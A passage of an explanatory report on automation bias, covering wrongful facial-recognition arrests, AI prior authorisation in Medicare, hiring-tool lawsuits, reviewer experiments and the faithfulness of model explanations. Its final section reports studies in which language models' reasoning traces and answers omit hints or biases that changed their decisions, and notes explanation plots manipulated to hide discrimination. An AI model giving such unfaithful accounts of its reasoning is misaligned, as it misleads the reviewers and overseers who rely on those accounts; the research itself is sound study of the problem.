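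The ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon, gives his side in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and police used the match and the identification to get a warrant. The ACLU of Florida alleges that police did not tell the judge that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, that Dillon lived five hours away, or that a search of number-plate records had not found his car nearby. Dillon had denied ever visiting the town when an investigator phoned him in December 2023, eight months before the arrest, according to *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit*.

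Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. The score measures how alike two images are, but it is easy to misread as a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture. The chance that a match is right also depends on how many faces the software searched. Suppose a database holds 10 million people and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million. A search will then return about ten innocent people and at most one guilty person, who may not be in the database.

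The line-up was weaker evidence than it seemed, because face recognition picks out people who look like the person police are seeking. A witness shown one of these people may well choose them even if they are innocent. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* warns that false matches can taint the rest of an investigation, and counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on this software. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that the case against them began with a computer search.

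Police sometimes know that a facial recognition match is not enough for an arrest. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the complaint in a lawsuit over the arrest of a man named Killinger in Reno, Nevada. According to the complaint, the arresting officer acknowledged in testimony in January 2026 that an arrest based on a match needed corroboration and that there had been none.

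These two cases are evidence of overreliance. They don't show whether the software is biased, because that would require error rates for different groups of people. Even an unbiased program would return innocent lookalikes, and police who treated them as suspects without further evidence would still arrest the wrong people.

### Prior approval in Medicare

Many American insurers refuse to pay for certain treatments unless the doctor gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, rarely used it until 1 January 2026, when the agency that runs Medicare began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states. The trial tests AI and similar tools in reviewing requests for selected services, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). The agency considers these services,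 which range from skin substitutes to diagnostic knee surgery, prone to fraud and waste. The trial could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026).

Private contractors review the requests. The agency says that AI helps flag requests and clinicians have the final say on refusals, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization*. But the health technology company SamaCare points out in *WISeR, AI, and Patient Access* that the contractors earn a share of the money Medicare saves. They can therefore profit from refusing treatment. The Dutch tax authority had a similar incentive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods.

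Complaints reached the public within months. Senator Maria Cantwell's office, which opposes the trial, published Washington State Hospital Association figures showing that patients waited two to four times longer for the procedures concerned. The figures come from three hospital systems with 16 sites, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*. RISE's *New report* describes an analysis by a Washington Post research service that also found delays across the six states. The digital rights group EFF sued for the agency's records and obtained about 1,000 pages, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from providers. EFF says the records show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients.

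The reports of delays are hard to dismiss because several sources with different interests agree about them. But the delays don't prove that the AI gives wrong answers, because any new approval step takes time, even if people do all the work. To find out how often the AI is wrong, independent doctors would have to review a sample of requests, including approved ones, without seeing its advice. Comparing the results for different groups of patients could then reveal bias.

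Political opposition has moved faster than this kind of evaluation. Senate Democrats have invoked a congressional review procedure, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the trial could be repealed after a determination by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

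### Job applicants and Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for many jobs through it without success. He alleges that its AI features score and screen applicants in ways that disadvantage people because of race, age or disability. His age claim is for disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

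Repeated rejection is weak evidence of bias. An applicant with an independent 2% chance of getting each job has about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Only a comparison across many applicants can show whether older people do worse than equally qualified younger ones, and Workday and its customers hold the data. According to the case summary in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some employers can turn the software's features on or off, so its role also varies.

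The federal court in northern California has let the case proceed but has not decided whether the allegations are true. In May 2025 it allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. They had until 7 March 2026 to join. At this stage the court gave more weight to Mobley's description of the software than to Workday's evidence, as the law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Workday can challenge the group claim once the two sides have exchanged evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

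Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March 2026 on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case changed little. The law firm Duane Morris describes a further decision on dismissal in June 2026, but more than a year after letting other applicants join the case, the court had still not decided whether the software discriminates.

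### Medical graduates and Cortex

American medical graduates apply to hospitals for residencies, the training posts they need to practise. Since July 2025, every programme that uses the main national application service has had free access to Cortex, a tool made by Thalamus. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the service, advertises that Cortex halves screening time on average. Cortex extracts grades from transcripts using optical character recognition, which converts images into text, and puts them on a common scale. It also uses AI to assess personal statements for characteristics such as interest in an academic career. The AAMC says that Thalamus does not use AI to score applications.

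Users noticed that some grades were wrong. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, summarising WIRED's reporting, describes physicians at a national meeting seeing applicants' grades change in the system. Futurism, also drawing on WIRED, reports that about 1,500 residency programmes use Cortex and that an editorial in the journal *The Laryngoscope* documented "persistent errors", including inaccurate letter grades.

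Thalamus replied in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* that its checks before the 2026 season had found many transcripts that the software could not read accurately. The company says that Cortex never displayed grades from these transcripts and directed users to the originals instead. When the new season's transcripts arrived, the company ran further checks, reviewed a sample by hand and removed transcripts with known errors. So both sides accept that the software misread some grades, but they disagree about how serious the problem was. No one has proved that any applicant lost a post because of it.

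Thalamus measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted grades that are correct) with recall (the share of all grades that the software extracts correctly):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 score for grades can still leave many applicants with an error. Suppose precision and recall are both 99%, which makes F1 99%, and each transcript has six grades. If errors are independent, about 6% of applicants will have at least one wrong or missing grade. If errors are concentrated in transcripts that the software reads badly, fewer applicants will be affected, but each may have several errors. Thalamus attributes most of the low accuracy to problems with the source documents. Applicants from medical schools whose transcripts are hard for the software to read may therefore have more errors, which would be a form of bias.

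Anyone using Cortex can open the original transcript and correct a wrong grade. But a programme director who opened every transcript would lose much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

### Would opening the models have helped?

In most of these cases a person had the final say, at least officially, yet people outside the organisation, including a childminding agency, an arrested man and hospital staff, did much to expose the problem. Outsiders also found the racial bias in the health risk score that American hospitals used, by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses. Amsterdam was the exception, because the city looked for bias in its own model and found it during a pilot. The Dutch benefits office, by contrast, ran its model for years and misled the regulator about the nationality data it held.

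Openness would have helped most in the Dutch case. Citizenship was on the list of risk factors, so anyone who could read the list could have objected in 2013. The benefits office's study reports that, after parliament had the model published, an April 2022 analysis found that a second indicator, derived from age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. But publishing the model could not have softened the all-or-nothing rule, and the fraud team with the largest disparity relied on people's assumptions.

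Smart Check was biased even though it was public and relatively easy to understand. The city discovered the bias by testing the model on real applicants. Afterwards, it gave journalists several versions of the model and data from the pilot, and this openness let them examine what had gone wrong.

Dillon needed the police to tell the judge how weak the face recognition match was and what evidence suggested he was not the culprit. The software's source code would have been little use to him. Patients in the Medicare trial and applicants screened by Workday have more to gain from records of outcomes, such as how often the software recommends refusal for each group and how often that recommendation is wrong. The software's owner can publish these figures only if it has recorded the outcomes and someone has checked which recommendations were right.

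## Do people catch the errors of a biased model?

Organisations usually rely on reviewers to catch an opaque model's mistakes, but AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Examples like the Medicare trial rarely show how often reviewers fail, because nobody has established which advice was wrong. Experimenters can measure the failure rate by using cases with known answers and choosing in advance which ones will come with misleading advice.

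### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

A randomised trial in 13 American states tested how a systematically biased model affects the people who use it. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the body with enough oxygen. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to have caused the respiratory failure.

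The clinicians judged two cases without a model, as a baseline, and were right 73.0% of the time. They judged another six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, an image meant to show which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from the baseline |
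|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | down 9.1 points |

Although the clinicians had the information they needed to judge each case themselves, the biased predictions made them less accurate than they were with no model. This drop was about four times as large as the gain from the standard predictions.

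Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect. Even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no model.

The clinicians judged patients on paper in a survey, and half the advice they saw came from a biased model. The loss may well be smaller on an ordinary ward, where doctors can go back and examine the patient and most of the advice may be sound. But a doctor whose patients mostly belong to a group the model misjudges could get bad advice as often as these clinicians did.

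### Choosing candidates for interview

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on hiring. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to read a job description and five men's résumés, and to pick three of the men to interview within four minutes. Four of the men were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group got the majority.

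Participants did one round without AI and three with recommendations from what they believed was an AI model. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to set the bias exactly. In the moderate version, the bias either matched or reversed preferences they had measured in three real language models. In the severe version, the AI recommended men from only one group. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

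| Bias of the AI | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants picked a White majority |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no preference on their own matched the AI's preference almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and fell measurably short of it only when the bias was severe. When choosing candidates for low-paid jobs, they resisted severe bias slightly more, picking a White majority 85% of the time when the AI recommended only White men and 14% of the time when it recommended none. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Most people went along with the AI even when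 its bias was as obvious as it could be, which supports a stronger claim than Wilson's.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI because the four serious candidates were equally good. A participant who used the recommendation to break a tie still picked qualified people and could have defended each choice. Discrimination appeared only in the pattern across many choices, which no participant saw. The participants were also online volunteers with no stake in who got the job. Recruiters have more at stake, but those who fill one vacancy at a time don't see the pattern either, so they could miss this kind of bias even if they reviewed each recommendation carefully.

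### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Doctors who use a language model can decide when to ask it for help and how to judge its answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in Pakistan designed to measure automation bias under these conditions. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

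*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that doctors scored an average of 84.9% when given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% when the recommendations contained planted errors. The score covered both their reasoning and their conclusions. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

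These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the doctors offered wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. The trial did not measure how much the doctors checked the advice, and it had no group who received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes another experiment that did make this kind of comparison. Researchers gave doctors identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced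 the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

The objection therefore seems at least partly right about the cause. The trial also lacked a group with no AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other doctors received. But neither point makes the reviewer a better safeguard, because the doctors still relied too much on wrong advice, and their training did not prevent it. The cause matters more for the remedy, since warning people about machines in particular may not help much if they give too much weight to any confident adviser.

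Some apparent overreliance is also coincidence, because a case that misleads a model may mislead a doctor too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates how much. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and in 38.8% where the doctor could not.

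Counting every match as overreliance would have greatly exaggerated the assistant's influence. The remaining gap of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the study does not settle whether the assistant misled anyone. Counting both right and wrong suggestions, the assistant helped overall. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. However, the doctors without suggestions could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the assistant, and the company that makes it is among the authors' affiliations.

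When a model fails to flag a problem, wrong information is a less natural explanation for people's mistakes. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten British specialists read 60 breast X-ray examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without it. The AI had given no false information about a particular spot, but the specialists seem to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. Students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly missed events that the aid had not flagged. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

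### A false label and the evidence against it

A reviewer who follows a biased model at first might still learn from the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an unusually good opportunity to do so in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

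The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 70 − 20 = 50 for both, on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, then rated its effectiveness on average at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second average was about right, so the labels affected the doctors' judgement mainly by making them overrate the drug for patients labelled highly sensitive.

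The doctors' decisions helped make the label look true. With the treatment rates above, an average doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the first group had received a drug that worked. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The mistake would have harmed the patients labelled hardly sensitive, who went without a useful drug more often.

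In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was now zero. The doctors rated the drug at 67.6 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. They had left about 19 of the 30 "hardly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of these would have recovered. Those recoveries should have been a strong hint that the drug was useless.

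Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to work within established classifications, and those in the study had no prior knowledge of the invented disease and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions, especially the early ones, but a weaker defence of the final ratings, in which the doctors judged what had happened to patients they had just treated. In a real clinic the evidence would be harder to use, because outcomes arrive late, patients differ in many ways, and a doctor may never see 60 similar cases close together.

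### Why people catch some errors and miss others

People catch many errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw the AI's figure beside the original table and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. The task was not sensitive and the participants were not professionals, but the sample was large enough to compare the effects of different conditions.

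How easily a person could see the error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could recognise only if they understood the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

In the worked example, catch rates like these would determine whether giving reviewers the model helps or harms group B. The model is wrong in 60 of that group's 200 cases. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturn 10% of its 140 right answers, which adds 14 errors. If they catch 82% of the model's errors, 11 remain and the total is 25, fewer than the 40 errors they would have made working alone. If they catch only 31%, 41 remain and the total is 55.

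Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking also explains why AI helps in some medical tasks and not in others. Software for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, marks a spot on the screen that the doctor can inspect immediately. In one randomised trial it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a written diagnosis, however, takes much the same work as reaching it independently. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results of Beck and colleagues well. It is also discouraging for the use of opaque models in sensitive decisions, since a caseworker or judge can rarely verify a risk score at a glance.

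Expertise only partly protects people from a model's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the AI, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

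| Experience of the radiologist | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice about twice as often as the others, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and that no patient depended on the answers. General credentials seem to help even less. The doctors in the Vinas experiments made the same mistakes as members of the public in an earlier version, and hiring experience did not help participants resist the biased AI in the résumé study. Expertise probably helps most when the reviewer could have answered the question confidently without the model.

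Extra work makes people less willing to disagree with a model. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. In a simple comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the other participants. An office that asks staff to justify every disagreement with a model should expect similar effects. Whether they are acceptable depends on how much harm comes from missing an error and from rejecting a correct output.

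Two other factors made little difference in this experiment. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not help either, although it was worth only £0.75 and most people could not expect to win it. Beck and colleagues suspect that participants were already trying hard, in which case the task's difficulty would have limited them more than their motivation did.

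The evidence is mixed on whether people who are sceptical of AI catch more of its errors. Beck and colleagues asked some participants for their views on AI a week before the task. The sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither a doctor's general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a measurable effect on how much the false labels influenced treatment.

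In the résumé study, people who called the AI's recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-White men for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to pick mostly White candidates than they had been without AI. The studies' results may differ because someone who doubts an emissions figure can check it in the table, while someone who doubts a label or a recommendation has no quick way to check it and may have nothing better to go on. The samples also differ greatly in size, and the smaller studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

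### Does regular use of AI erode skill?

Reviewers can catch a model's errors only if they can still do the task themselves. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people stop practising because a machine does the work. The best-known evidence that AI can cause it comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

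Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations on days when the software was off. The 6-percentage-point fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to support may become less motivated and attentive when it is missing. If so, randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had also become used to it.

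Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this extra workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

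The results with the software on strengthen these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the 28.4% they found before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, which suggests a rate of around 36% if nothing else had changed. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely to explain much of the shortfall as doctors becoming less attentive even with the software running.

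A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no sign of deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

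| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. It is unclear whether they kept the gain, because the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics. Several of these doctors also performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

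For the experienced doctors, who most closely match those in Poland, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. So the Norwegian study makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a moderate one. It also measured a different outcome with different software, and its doctors stopped using the software entirely, while those in Poland alternated between working with and without it. The evidence that AI erodes skill is weak and comes from 32 doctors performing one procedure. Neither study tested what happens after years of use, or to people who learn a job with AI from the start.

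### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to work either with access to GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the 50 doctors' median score on difficult written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a doctor who copied its answers would probably have outscored most of the others.

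Underreliance may explain part of the gap, because some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Others may have asked poor questions and never received the good answers, which would need a different solution. The trial did not measure which of these happened. The size of the gap may also have changed, because GPT-4 is now an old model and doctors have had time to become more familiar with such tools.

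In a clearer example, from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one of the AI's figures was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted it. The rest did not understand the rules well enough to judge the answer, which is also why participants had accepted most of the AI's conceptual errors. Urging such reviewers to trust the model less would make them catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers.

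## Do explanations and warnings make reliance safer?

Reviewers catch errors that are easy to check and miss many of the others. Organisations often respond by adding an explanation of the model's output or a warning that it may be wrong. An explanation can help only if it describes what drove the output and reviewers then reject more of the wrong advice. In the trial of hospital clinicians and a biased diagnostic model, explanations recovered little, if any, of the lost accuracy.

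### Heat maps and unsuspected shortcuts

Most explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, which means that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. A common kind, feature attribution, gives every part of the input a score for its contribution. This is easy when a model simply adds up points. If a risk score gives 3 points for each past offence, four offences contribute 12 points. An image model has no such sum, so the simplest method calculates how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. For an output f and a pixel x, this is the derivative:

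attribution of x = ∂f / ∂x

Repeating the calculation for every pixel and colouring the image by the results gives a heat map. These maps tend to be noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, gradually fades in the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect along the way.

A heat map covers one image at a time. Suppose a model detects arthritis partly by recognising the tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays. The map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag, so to discover the shortcut, someone has to look at the map of a tagged one, see that the tag is highlighted and realise that it should not matter.

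Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with faults of this kind to see whether explanations would expose them. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to training images of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

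When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the faulty models' heat maps usually highlighted it. For hand X-rays, these maps had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault. No method reliably exposed the blurred background. On untagged images, most methods gave somewhat different maps for faulty and sound models, but a hospital that has only the faulty model can't compare its maps with those of a sound one.

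The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median rating of the faulty model.

| Explanation | People not told about possible shortcuts | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Training images that influenced the output most | 3 | 3 |
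| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Among people who knew of no shortcut, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. Heat maps and concept scores did this without lowering the sound model's rating. Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rated the faulty model below neutral. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes, so they help only someone who already suspects what the model might be relying on.

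A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way to evaluate explanations and concludes that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two conclusions may be compatible, because a statistical measure can find a difference between the explanations of a faulty model and a sound one even if a person would not notice it.

A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. The method combines each value of that input with real people's other details, which produces some unrealistic cases, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. Xin, Huang and Hooker exploited this by changing a model's output mainly in unrealistic cases. UNSW Business School's *Beyond black box AI* reports that they could make a discriminatory model look neutral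 in the plot while keeping almost all its original predictions. They tested this manipulation on car insurance claims and criminal records. A regulator who accepted such a plot as proof of fairness could approve a model that discriminated against real applicants.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace is easier to read than a heat map because it is written in ordinary language. It is faithful if it includes what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by asking a model a question twice, once with an added hint. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint should appear in a faithful trace.

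*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features of a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's output without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that hints that influenced the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

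Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace contained an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not consistently better. By kind of hint, the rate was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% for those attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5% for hints that the model had given the same answer before. The last two are closer to what a model might find in a real case file, such as a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier decision.

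These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A second method of judging the same traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The difference between the trace and the final answer probably matters more to reviewers. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero, so a reviewer who saw only its answers would not have learned of the hint.

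Similar omissions occur in sensitive applications as well as in artificial exam questions with planted hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of job, loan and university applications designed to differ in one feature. It looked for features that changed the decision significantly often but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Most of the biases it found involved gender, race or ethnicity. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a more formal tone, and three favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English.

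The biases typically changed approval rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion instead of the majority one. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one case and as outweighed by their creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation would have found an ordinary financial reason for the decision.

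Even a trace that mentions a sensitive feature can mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, but in loan cases it tended to dismiss them as irrelevant. The researchers counted these dismissals as mentions, even though the demographics could still have affected the decision. Another weakness is that a language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended feature. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate features after checking for this, but some flawed pairs probably remained.

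Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can help people monitor a model even if the traces do not fully reflect its computation. This seems right for an auditor who reads hundreds of traces, because the auditor will eventually see a feature that appears in one in eight affected cases. A reviewer with a single file is much less likely to see it.

### What explanations do to reviewers

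People may follow a model's suggestions just as closely whether or not they come with explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for written cases of sepsis. An AI suggestion changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour compared with no suggestion, and a suggestion with a list of the most influential features changed it by 85. How closely the doctors followed the AI was unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were, so a staff survey would be a poor way to judge an explanation's effect. The study could not show whether the changes were good for patients, because these cases have no agreed correct dose.

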